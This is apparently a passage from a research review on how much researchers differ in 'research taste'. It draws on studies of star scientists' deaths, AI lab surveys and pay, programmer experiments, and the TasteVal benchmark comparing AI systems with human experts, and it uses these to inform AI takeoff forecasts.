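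These newcomers did not publish more overall. They published more in the dead scientist's field and less in others, so the deaths changed the direction of research. It is hard to value what the other fields lost as a result.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who was lost | Whose output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues, *Superstar Extinction* | 112 star life scientists | Coauthors, on any topic | −8%, or −5% without joint papers |
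| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 inventors | Co-inventors, after 8 years | −15% |
| Oettl | Helpful immunologists | Coauthors | −14% to −16%, relative to deaths of ordinary immunologists |
| Oettl | Productive but not especially helpful immunologists | Coauthors | No clear difference from deaths of ordinary immunologists |
| Waldinger, 2009 draft | Dismissed German scientists | Coauthors | −13% in physics, −16.5% in chemistry |
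| Waldinger | Dismissed German scientists | Department colleagues | None |
| Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* | 452 star life scientists | Former collaborators, within the star's fields | −21% |
| Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* | 452 star life scientists | Outsiders, within the star's fields | +9% |

Some of these results are consistent even though they seem to conflict. Collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the star's fields, but their total output fell by only 5% to 8%, presumably because they also worked on other subjects. Some may have stopped working on the star's topics altogether.

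The contrast between coauthors and department colleagues is also consistent across studies. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more productivity than coauthors elsewhere. Working on the same questions as a star seems to matter more than working at the same institution.

Waldinger found that losing stars did not harm the colleagues who stayed, which is harder to reconcile with Chandra and Xu's finding that stars account for most of an institution's effect on output. Stars may gather at institutions that help everyone in other ways, such as through better equipment or students. German science in the 1930s may also have depended less on large laboratories, where a star can share staff and machines with others.

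The findings also conflict on old collaborations. Waldinger found that only recent coauthors lost output, while Azoulay and colleagues found losses even among people who had not written with the star for years. Perhaps dismissal interrupted joint projects but not all exchange of ideas, whereas death ends both. Dismissed scientists who emigrated could still send letters, and scientists of the time often discussed their research by post. This explanation is a guess, and the difference could equally come from the periods or fields.

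### Discoveries made twice

A scientist was more replaceable if someone else was about to make the same discovery. Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Even discoveries that appear to have a single author would usually have had others, because researchers who learn that someone else got there first often abandon the work and leave no record of it.

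Merton's favourite case was the physicist Lord Kelvin. In about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses, Merton found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made independently. Almost any of them would have reached science without Kelvin, but it took 30 other scientists, several of them very distinguished, to match all 32. Merton concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take many people. On this view, a great scientist can be far more productive than anyone else even if every one of their discoveries is replaceable.

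More recently, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to work out the structure of proteins. Biologists deposit their structures in a shared database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams were working on the same protein without knowing each other's results. Teams that lost the race usually published anyway and received about 20% fewer citations than the winners, a much smaller penalty than if the first team had received all the credit.

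Such races are most likely where many people can see that a problem is important and how to attack it. They therefore provide little evidence about another part of taste, the ability to find problems nobody else has noticed. A researcher with an idea that nobody else would have had for thirty years has no rival whose progress an economist could measure.

### Credit and delay

Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever published it, but that person's counterfactual contribution is often only that the discovery happened sooner. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a scientist's memoir, suggests that without Watson and Crick, others would have found the double helix structure of DNA within a year or two. The memoir describes its author's own discoveries in the same way. For example, the author found that a protein known from the prostate also occurs in the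 breast, which became obvious once other scientists had sequenced the active genes in breast cancer cells.

Those are one person's guesses, but even a short delay would not mean that the discoverer had ordinary taste. Suppose a median researcher needs an average of four years to solve a problem, and a star with four times the taste needs one. Eight median researchers and the star all work on it separately, each with the same budget and a constant chance of success per month. On average, somebody solves it after four months with the star and six months without, so removing the star delays the discovery by only two months.

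In this example, credit is a better guide to taste than the delay is. The star wins one race in three and each of the others wins one in twelve, which matches the fourfold difference in taste. The delay is short because eight other people, each with their own budget, were working on the same problem.

An AI company may not have that alternative, because experiment compute is the scarce resource in the takeoff models. If the company has enough compute for only one of these nine budgets, giving it to a median researcher instead of the star sets the company back three years rather than two months. Evidence that science as a whole can replace its stars is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory with limited compute can. Competition changes the calculation again, because several companies may be pursuing the same idea.

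### The star's own lost work

Studies of scientists' deaths measure how a scientist affected other people's research. They can detect helpful influence, which economists call a spillover, and obstruction, as when a star's presence keeps others out of a field. But they don't measure the research the star would have done. In *Lost voices*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder (2015) compares this loss to the songs that Janis Joplin and John Lennon never wrote.

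The omission is large enough to change how the field results look. On average, the 452 stars had published about 4 papers a year since finishing their degrees. Before any change, outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in each of a star's fields, and the average star had 6.8 fields. An 8.6% increase is therefore about 2 extra papers a year across all of a star's fields. Azoulay and colleagues also tried a different statistical method, which gives nearly 3. By this rough count, outsiders did not fully replace the papers the star would have written, although some of those would probably have been on new subjects.

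It also means that these studies provide very little evidence about the top-to-median ratio. Imagine a field of 50 researchers with equal budgets, of whom 49 have median taste and one star has 3.7 times as much. If a median researcher takes over the star's budget, the field's progress falls by 5%, or by 30% if the star had 22 times the median taste. A study that counts only the other 49 researchers' output will find no change in either case, unless the star had been helping or hindering them.

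### Two interpretations

This evidence may mean that stars matter less than their output suggests. Department colleagues carry on as before, newcomers write influential papers in the star's field, and someone else would soon have made many of the same discoveries. Some of a star's citations may therefore come from having a good topic that others would have used equally well. However, fields replace their stars by drawing in more people from elsewhere, and several ordinary researchers can replace one exceptional researcher without any of them being as good.

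The other interpretation is that a star's taste keeps a field working in one direction. Outsiders' papers grew by 13% in fields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars and by 4% in the rest. In the first group, outsiders' papers grew by 14% where few or none of the star's former collaborators sat on NIH grant panels, and did not grow where more of them did. These are correlations, and other differences between the fields could explain them.

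Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars rarely kept them out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel and three had edited a journal. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay says the changes that followed were probably gradual shifts in consensus, not scientific revolutions. The psychologist Dean Simonton responds that it still matters that the course of ordinary science depends on individual stars.

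Outsiders may also have had good reason to stay away if the star was likely to solve the best problems first. Their arrival after the star's death would then be evidence of how good the star was, not of a stale field. But this does not explain why the newcomers' most successful papers used different and more recent ideas, which suggests that the field had been missing useful ones.

If stars do direct other people's research, their taste, good or bad, affects far more than their own experiments. Activity after a star's death increased most in fields where the star's research had been losing momentum. Azoulay and colleagues stress that a star's last few years are a poor guide to a whole career, and that most stars probably did much more good than harm. Their results still give reason to doubt that a researcher who once had excellent taste will always have it.

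*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes a parallel in AI research. After deep learning took over the field in the early 2010s, researchers who stuck more closely to their earlier topics published more papers than those who adapted, but without a matching gain in impact. Teams with older collaborations had both lower output and lower impact, which suggests that shared experience can become a handicap when methods change. In the life sciences, though, the influx of newcomers was largest after the deaths of younger stars, and there was little sign of it after the deaths of older ones, so age alone does not explain the effect.

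## Surveys, pay and testimony from AI laboratories

Researchers at AI companies have seen which experiments their colleagues chose to run on the same machines and how those choices turned out. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that research taste varies a great deal even within one company, based on conversations with these researchers, a small survey, and differences in what the companies pay.

### The survey behind AI 2027

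Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, or 3.25 times for taste alone, excluding engineering skill. Before seeing any answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated the overall figure at 4.

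Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of 1.9 for engineering. On a logarithmic scale, taste makes up 64% of the gap between the median and the best, compared with 37.5% in Shockley's example of eight equal skills. This split is rough because medians from separate questions don't necessarily combine this way. Still, the respondents evidently thought judgement mattered more than execution.

Eight answers would leave a lot of uncertainty even if they came from a random sample. Kokotajlo and Lifland used half of the overall gap, in log terms, and their 90% interval for that half was 1.25 to 5. This implies a range of 1.6 to 25 for the whole gap.

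The sample wasn't random either. Friends of people who forecast an intelligence explosion have probably discussed the subject with them, and may be unusually inclined to believe in large differences. But their median answer was well above 4, so they did not simply repeat the forecasters' opinion.

Another problem is that "best" is ambiguous. A respondent might have imagined a one-in-a-thousand researcher, the top 1% of the company, or the strongest person in a team of twenty. Assuming taste is lognormal, an answer of 3.25 implies a top-to-median ratio of 3.25 if "best" meant one in a thousand, 4.8 if it meant the top 1%, and about 9 if it meant the top 5%. In the AI Futures Model's median case, better taste is enough to make progress accelerate once the ratio passes about 5.2, so this ambiguity alone could change the forecast.

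### Judging a company that has never existed

Nobody has worked at a company where every researcher is exactly as good as the median, or as good as the best, so the respondents had to extrapolate from projects led by stronger and weaker colleagues. Those colleagues probably also worked on different problems and had different amounts of compute.

The respondents disagreed even about how much AI assistance was already speeding up algorithmic progress at their own workplaces. The five who answered this optional question gave multipliers from about 1.05 to 2. Based on the other answers, the forecasters suspected that at least two people had confused labour productivity with overall progress. This mistake would inflate the overall figure of 6.25 more than the figure for taste, because faster coding adds little to overall progress when compute is scarce.

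Other surveys have had a similar problem. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that people often think about speed instead of value, which would make their answers too high. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour when the project hardly needed one. People could easily make the same mistake when judging a colleague who finishes projects very quickly.

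Self-assessment is unreliable as well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. It also describes a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. When the question was about human occupations instead, the median was 2116. Neither result shows whether the eight friends' estimates were too high or too low, but if rewording a question can move a forecast by 69 years, it could presumably move a ratio from 3 to 5.

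### Better staff or more compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected opinions on compute, which help check the size of the staff effect. In a Twitter poll with 185 votes, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar poll on Slack. Their median estimates were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for leading AI companies, because research there depends more on compute.

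At that rate, ten times the compute makes research 2.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the compute makes it 6.25 times as fast. Replacing a median workforce with one that matches the company's best person would therefore speed up research as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. The 3.25-fold gain from taste alone would be equivalent to a 19-fold increase. The AI Futures Model assumes higher returns to compute, and with its exponent of 0.65 the same gain in taste is equivalent to a sixfold increase.

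A company whose staff have ordinary judgement could plausibly need six times as much compute to keep up with a rival whose staff are excellent. A hundredfold requirement is harder to believe. Either the respondents overestimated the effect of better staff, or the compute polls underestimated the effect of more compute.

The conversion also matters for comparing sources, because Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by the compute a researcher saves, whereas the survey question was about the speed of progress. The same two researchers could have a ratio of 3.25 by the survey's measure and between 6 and 19 by Jaffe and Sherburn's.

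### Twelve more answers

The developers of the AI Futures Model later used survey answers from 12 people to test the shape of the taste distribution. The model assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor. With a top-to-median ratio of 3.7, that factor is 1.53. A researcher at the 90th percentile, 1.28 standard deviations above the median, then has 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the best researcher has 2.2 times the taste of the 90th-percentile researcher.

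The developers compared two factors in each person's answers: the gain in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, and the same gain between the median and the top. If the model's assumption is right, the ratio of the first to the second is 1. For someone who thought the best researcher had 3.7 times the median's taste but 3 times the 90th percentile's, the ratio would be 1.2, because most of the gain would come near the top.

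The median score was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both are close to what the model assumes, though the developers advise treating the result with great caution.

A score near 1 is easy to get by accident, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. A respondent who says that the best researcher is twice as good as a strong one and four times as good as an ordinary one scores 0.94 without having thought about distributions. The 12 guesses also cannot distinguish a lognormal from its main rival, a power law, which would score 1.12 with a ratio of 3.7. They are some evidence against a low ceiling on ability, since Zener's curve for the Los Alamos laboratory, in which output levels off near the top, would score 0.74.

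The test also doesn't measure how large the differences are. Respondents could score 1 whether they thought the best researcher was twice as good as the median or 20 times as good.

### How much room for improvement researchers see

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each chose a large project they had worked on and considered how it would have gone if every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. The copies had the same ability as the originals, so they would make better choices only because they had more time to think.

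The interviewers asked how much faster experimental work would go if the copies designed experiments better, and how much faster the whole project would go if they allocated people and compute better. Both questions are at least partly about research taste.

| Researcher | Gain from better experiment design | Gain from better allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | Some, but less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs |
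| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | Very little |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 5% |

Two of the five interviewees expected far more careful thought about experiments to bring a gain of no more than 15%. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argued that noise in experimental results limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that past experiments offer little guidance about what to try next. One researcher, however, guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which case researchers who chose better could find more of the few experiments that matter most.

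The sceptical answers seem to conflict with the survey's ratio of 3.25, but both could be right if a company's best researchers already make its most important choices. The median researcher's taste could then be much worse than the best researcher's without the company losing much, and extra thinking time would help only with decisions already made with good judgement. The company's experience would therefore be a poor guide to how it would do if all its choices were made with median taste.

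Most interviewees thought the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously. Another thought companies lose a great deal because executives can take in only so much information and some teams work on things of doubtful value. But this researcher guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run despite these problems.

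Forethought found all five interviewees through its interviewers' professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress, which makes their doubts about better experiment design more striking. Asking about each source of improvement separately also seems to have raised the estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the separate gains multiply to an average of 14, while the interviewees' direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5.

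### Careers judged by their best work

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, from personal acquaintance with top researchers, that exceptional ability at one thing outweighs incompetence at the rest of the job. Some of the most influential people Wei has seen are terrible presenters with no sense of office politics, and one probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview.

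This is good evidence that taste and implementation are separate skills, at least at the extremes. It fits less well with Shockley's idea that output is the product of many skills, because then one very weak skill would make output low. Presumably colleagues in a company can write the code that a researcher with excellent taste but poor implementation skills cannot. If so, a person's output depends mostly on their strongest skill, and the argument that multiplied skills produce a lognormal distribution is weaker for companies than for scientists who work alone.

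Wei also says that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. A career is judged by its best five works, not by its average work. If so, the researchers whom everyone considers the best have had some luck.

Suppose that a large group of researchers have identical taste, that each runs 50 projects, and that luck makes project values vary as much as it did for physicists' papers in the Q model, where the log spread due to luck was 0.96. If the researchers are ranked by their most valuable project, the one-in-a-thousand researcher's best project is worth 6.3 times the median researcher's. If they are ranked by the average value of their projects, the ratio is below 2.

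The resemblance to the survey's 6.25 is a coincidence. But anyone who identifies the best researchers by their greatest successes, then imagines a company full of them, will mistake some of this luck for ability. Colleagues also hear a researcher's reasons before an experiment runs, and can notice whether the researcher predicts results correctly or just tries a lot of things. Surveying colleagues about a researcher's predictions instead of overall quality would make better use of what they know.

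### What AI researchers earn

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that star researchers at leading laboratories earn over $30 million a year. Most of their colleagues earn around a million dollars, and a postdoctoral researcher in AI earns about $50,000. These figures are rough, and the figure for stars comes from news reports. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to recruit top researchers from OpenAI.

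Pay was a poor measure of output in Shockley's laboratories, where salaries differed much less than publications did. In AI, pay may instead differ more than output does. If pay were proportional to taste, the pay gaps in AI would settle the argument about takeoff, since even a ratio of 10 is well past the tipping point of 5.2.

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in income. This "superstar effect" requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that several less able people be a poor substitute for one better person.

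Epoch AI gives the example of the 100-metre final at the 2012 Olympics, which Usain Bolt won by only 0.12 seconds, yet few people remember who came second. Two slower sprinters cannot combine to beat Bolt, and billions of people can watch the same race. Truck drivers serve one customer at a time, and a driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times the median. The ratio is 4.2 for actors, whose work can reach any number of people. Acting talent may also vary more than driving skill, so reach may not explain the whole difference.

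AI research meets both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a few models, so one improvement can reach all of them. When compute is scarce, hiring more people is a poor substitute for a star researcher's judgement.

### A one per cent improvement

A laboratory that spends $10 billion on experiment compute would gain $100 million from someone who made that compute 1% more useful, if the gain is valued at the price of 1% more compute. The laboratory could rationally pay nearly $100 million to hire a researcher with even this small an advantage over the next best candidate.

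The size of the budget determines how much skill a given salary implies. The table shows the improvements that would justify salaries of $30 million and $100 million. Epoch AI thinks a star earns roughly $30 million a year.

| Compute affected by the researcher's choices | Improvement worth $30 million | Improvement worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 3% | 10% |
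| $10 billion | 0.3% | 1% |

The example probably undervalues taste, because in the AI Futures Model compute has diminishing returns and taste does not. Even if compute were the only constraint, a company would need about 1.5% more compute to get 1% more research effort, so a 1% improvement in taste would be worth $150 million. However, few people influence every experiment a company runs. A researcher whose choices affect a tenth of the $10 billion would have to improve that part by 10% to be worth the same $100 million.

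Competition between employers can also raise a researcher's pay without any change in the researcher's ability. Suppose one laboratory spends $10 billion on experiments and its rivals spend $1 billion each. A researcher who would make any of these budgets 1% more useful is worth $100 million to the first laboratory but only $10 million to the others, so the first can hire that person for slightly more than $10 million. If a second laboratory then raises its budget to $10 billion, the two can bid the salary up to nearly $100 million.

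Epoch AI adds that laboratories behave as if they were racing for a prize that may be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even if the prize were $1 trillion, raising the chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. High-frequency traders spend heavily on tiny gains in speed for the same reason. The total gain to society may be much smaller than the gain to the company, because one company's better chance of winning is largely another's loss.

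### Other reasons for high pay

Epoch AI points out that researchers who change employers may also know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer has never run. Knowing that a method failed at large scale could save a laboratory the entire cost of finding out, even if the researcher had no part in choosing the experiment. This knowledge goes out of date, so if it explained most of the high offers, people who had recently left a leading laboratory would be offered far more than equally talented people who had left two years earlier.

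Many highly paid researchers are also managers. Their pay may reflect skill at organising a team, or simply the size of the team, rather than their own choice of experiments. Hiring a famous researcher can also signal to investors and potential recruits that a laboratory is serious. After the dismissals of German scientists in the 1930s, departments that had lost stars became worse at attracting other good scientists, which suggests that stars do help with recruitment.

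Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so few people have had the chance to show that they can direct one. Wei thinks interviews are especially bad at identifying great AI researchers, because they punish mistakes and miss exceptional strengths. Employers who cannot recognise talent in advance will compete for the people whose successes are already public, though there may be many equally good researchers who have never had a large budget. Companies may also be wrong about how much these people matter, a possibility that Epoch AI raises in a footnote.

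### Pay can understate ability as well

All of these explanations make pay differences larger than differences in taste. But pay could also understate differences in taste, because an employer bases its offer on what one more star would add to the stars it already has, which could be much less than the first one added.

Epoch AI describes a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each additional researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. Researchers in the model search independently and find ideas at a rate that depends on how many are left. If the first star researcher finds half of the available ideas, the second finds half of the remainder, and the fifth finds about 3% of the original total. A laboratory with four stars would pay an equally good fifth a sixteenth of what the first was worth.

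This may explain why even the largest offers are small compared with what the takeoff models imply. If one person could raise the taste behind a $10 billion budget from the median to 3.7 times the median, they would add $27 billion of value, which is 270 times the packages that Meta allegedly offered. Laboratories already employ people with excellent taste, so no single recruit adds nearly that much. The forecasts are about improving the judgement behind every experiment at once, which no employer has ever had the chance to price.

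Pay is also not fully independent of the survey. The executives who approve these packages work with the people Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed and have heard the same stories about brilliant colleagues. High offers show that the executives believe these stories strongly enough to spend money on them, which a questionnaire doesn't require. But a mistaken belief in the stories would produce both the large ratios in the survey and the large salaries.

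## Researchers compared on the same problem

Surveys and salaries both depend on what people at AI companies believe about their colleagues. An experiment can measure differences between researchers directly by giving several of them the same task, tools and compute and recording how far each one gets. This removes the advantages of a larger team, a richer university or an early success, which can be mistaken for ability when researchers are compared by their number of papers.

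When researchers work on the same problem, their results still depend partly on luck, because one of them may happen to try the right idea first. The results also reflect differences in execution, unless someone else writes the code for everyone. The most famous experiment of this kind compared programmers and mostly measured execution.

### The 28-to-1 programmer

In 1966, Grant and Sackman asked twelve experienced programmers to debug programs they had written to the same specification. Half worked at a terminal, while the others handed in their programs and waited two hours for each result. Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* that debugging was faster at a terminal, but they thought the "striking individual differences" between programmers were perhaps the more important finding. On one task the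 slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1 that became famous.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reexamined the original data and found that the 28:1 ratio mixes people who had a terminal with people who did not. Within either group, the largest ratio is 14. Three of the twelve people had used assembly language, which is laborious to program in, instead of the recommended high-level language. Leaving them out lowers the ratio to 9.5.

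A ratio of 28 among twelve people and a ratio of 14 among six both imply a log spread (σ) of about 1.0, so halving the ratio makes little difference here. The gap between the slowest and the fastest grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody extreme. In a bell curve, the slowest and fastest of twelve people are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.53 for six people. Even with the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.42, the best of a thousand researchers would have about 15 times the taste of the worst.

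A larger body of data lowers the estimate. Prechelt collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 software tasks. The median time of the slower half of each group was typically about 2 times that of the faster half, and the ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was typically 2 to 3. A 1984 field study of 166 professional developers, who all solved the same task, found a ratio of 1.9 between the slower and faster halves.

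If work times are lognormal, a ratio of 2 between the slower and faster halves implies a σ of 0.51 and a top-to-median ratio of 4.9. The figures for the quarters imply a top-to-median ratio between 2.5 and 4.4. Programmers working under equal conditions therefore seem to differ in speed about as much as the AI Futures Model assumes researchers differ in taste, and much less than scientists differ in how many papers they publish.

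Most of Prechelt's subjects were students with similar training, so the differences in a workplace may be larger. Many could also finish sooner by doing worse work, which can hide differences in skill. For example, review times for a program differed little, probably because the better reviewers found more defects instead of finishing early. But luck also affects work times, which makes people look more different than they are.

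These differences are larger than the survey behind AI 2027 would suggest. Its answers implied that engineering skill contributed a factor of only 1.9 to the gap between the best and the median researcher. Either the respondents underrated differences in execution, or AI companies hire programmers who are more alike than the people in these experiments.

### Taking the programming away

Researchers used RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from 2024, to compare AI agents with human experts on the same tasks. However, participants had to program as well as choose experiments, so a good score could come from either skill. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to separate the two.

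*TasteVal* has eight tasks, which include selecting training data, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. The details are secret, so that no AI system can learn the answers in training. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 carries out everyone's experiments from written descriptions, without being told whether a human or an AI system wrote them.

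Two automatic monitors keep the agent from contributing its own research taste. One rejects descriptions so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions, as well as descriptions that dictate the code. The other sends back any report in which the agent interprets its results or suggests what to try next. Participants see each attempt's score on one set of data, but their final result depends on a second set whose scores they never see. This makes it harder to win by pursuing improvements that are due to chance.

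Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI processor, which must be used within 120 hours of ordinary time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had done research directly related to their tasks, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the literature first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They worked for a median of 67 hours, and attempts cost $9,123 on average, including the expert's salary.

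Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the hours each needed to reach the lower of the two final scores. If an AI system needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its compute multiplier is 0.25. They average these multipliers over six attempts at each task and then over the tasks.

People and AI systems may show less taste when they cannot see the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 both direct the experiments and write the code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coding agent, so there was no detectable difference.

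They ran no such check on the human experts, who seem to have found the arrangement harder. The monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per attempt from the experts in the baseline, usually because they had left out necessary details, compared with 0.5 from the best AI system. Across all the experts, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. Rejections used no compute, but an expert who was still learning to give instructions may have had less attention for the research.

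### AI systems pass the expert baseline

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 relative to the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The table also gives a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of the compute needed to reach them. A naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

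| Participant | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both include 1, so those systems may be no better than the best experts. The estimates are uncertain mainly because a system's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so an average over eight tasks depends heavily on which eight they are. This variation also suggests that taste is less of a single ability than the takeoff models assume, at least in AI.

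The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores show no clear acceleration, and the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold while the performance multiplier rose by only 63%. The difference can be this large because a slightly better score can take several times as much compute late in an attempt.

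The newest systems' multipliers are measured indirectly. Once an AI system has passed the expert's best score, comparing the two shows how quickly the system reached that score but not how far it improved on it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest systems with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into expert units using other systems that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. The conversion factor varies as much as ninefold between tasks. The recent doubling time does not depend much on these choices, and its median is between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every alternative analysis they tried.

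In a harder version of four tasks, the models knew they would be scored but not how, and they saw no scores while they worked. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version and would presumably have done worse on it too, so AI's standing relative to people may have fallen by less than half.

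The experts and AI systems also worked differently. The experts in the baseline proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt, about twice as many as Opus 5.5. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely repeated a run to check whether a gain was due to chance. Despite this weakness, Fable 5.1 matched or beat the best experts on average.

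More thinking also seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model began to predict results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no change. If more thinking also helps people, some of the difference between two experts may come from how long they think, which *TasteVal* does not hold constant.

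### How good the best of three experts is

*TasteVal* gave about three experts per task the same problem and equipment, so it could provide the first direct measurement of how much human researchers differ in taste. Jaffe and Sherburn mention "a large variance in human performance" and plot the middle range of scores for all tasks together. They do not report how much experts' scores differed within any one task, and their baseline uses only the best attempt at each task.

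Those figures would be useful but not decisive. If the true σ were 0.42, data from eight groups of three experts would typically narrow it only to between about 0.31 and 0.64. The corresponding top-to-median ratios are 2.6 and 7.2, on opposite sides of the AI Futures Model's tipping point of 5.2. The estimate would also include luck, since each of the 24 experts made only one attempt.

The missing spread also makes it hard to say where Opus 5.5 would rank among human researchers. Suppose the experts were typical staff at an AI company, with three on each task. The best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the median. With the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.42, that person has 1.4 times the median researcher's taste (e^(0.42 × 0.85) = 1.43). An AI system with 2.3 times the best expert's taste would then have about 3.3 times the median's, which is the level of a one-in-400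 researcher. This is slightly below the 3.7 times that the model gives for a one-in-a-thousand researcher.

The result changes if the experts were better than typical staff. If they all came from the company's top tenth, the best of three would typically have 2.4 times the median's taste, and Opus 5.5 would have 5.5 times the median's, already well above the best human in the model. The experts' past employers alone don't show where they would rank within a laboratory.

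Luck could have the opposite effect. If the three experts had identical taste, but chance made the compute they needed vary with a log spread of 0.42, the best attempt would again look 1.4 times as good as a typical one. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the best human attempt with the average of six AI attempts, so the human baseline probably includes some good luck and may understate AI's advantage over an expert with average luck.

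A wider human spread would put the same AI system lower in the human ranking, because large differences between people would be more common. With a σ of 1.0, the best of three typical staff members would have 2.3 times the median's taste and Opus 5.5 would have 5.4 times, but about one human researcher in 21 would be at least as good as Opus 5.5.

### Putting the trend into takeoff models

The AI Futures Model uses the human spread and the taste slope to calculate how fast AI's taste improves. *TasteVal* measures this directly. The compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general AI ability. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings imply a doubling about every 8 points.

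Jaffe and Sherburn put 4.6 into the model and kept Kokotajlo's other settings. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model's simplified equations, with β at its December 2025 value, the same change makes each doubling of research speed take 0.70 times as long as the previous one, instead of 0.89 times.

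If a direct measurement like this is reliable, forecasters would not need the human top-to-median ratio to estimate how fast AI's taste improves or whether successive doublings of research speed get shorter. They would still need it to estimate where AI's taste ranks among human researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn call their results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and the calculation needs three assumptions about taste:

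1. The trend since December 2025 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
2. Parts of taste that the test leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures.
3. Taste improves as fast in research on large clusters of processors as it does on one processor.

The first assumption matters a great deal. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. At that rate, each doubling of research speed would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. The steeper trend is based on less than a year of releases, and its 95% interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, includes the value Kokotajlo was already using.

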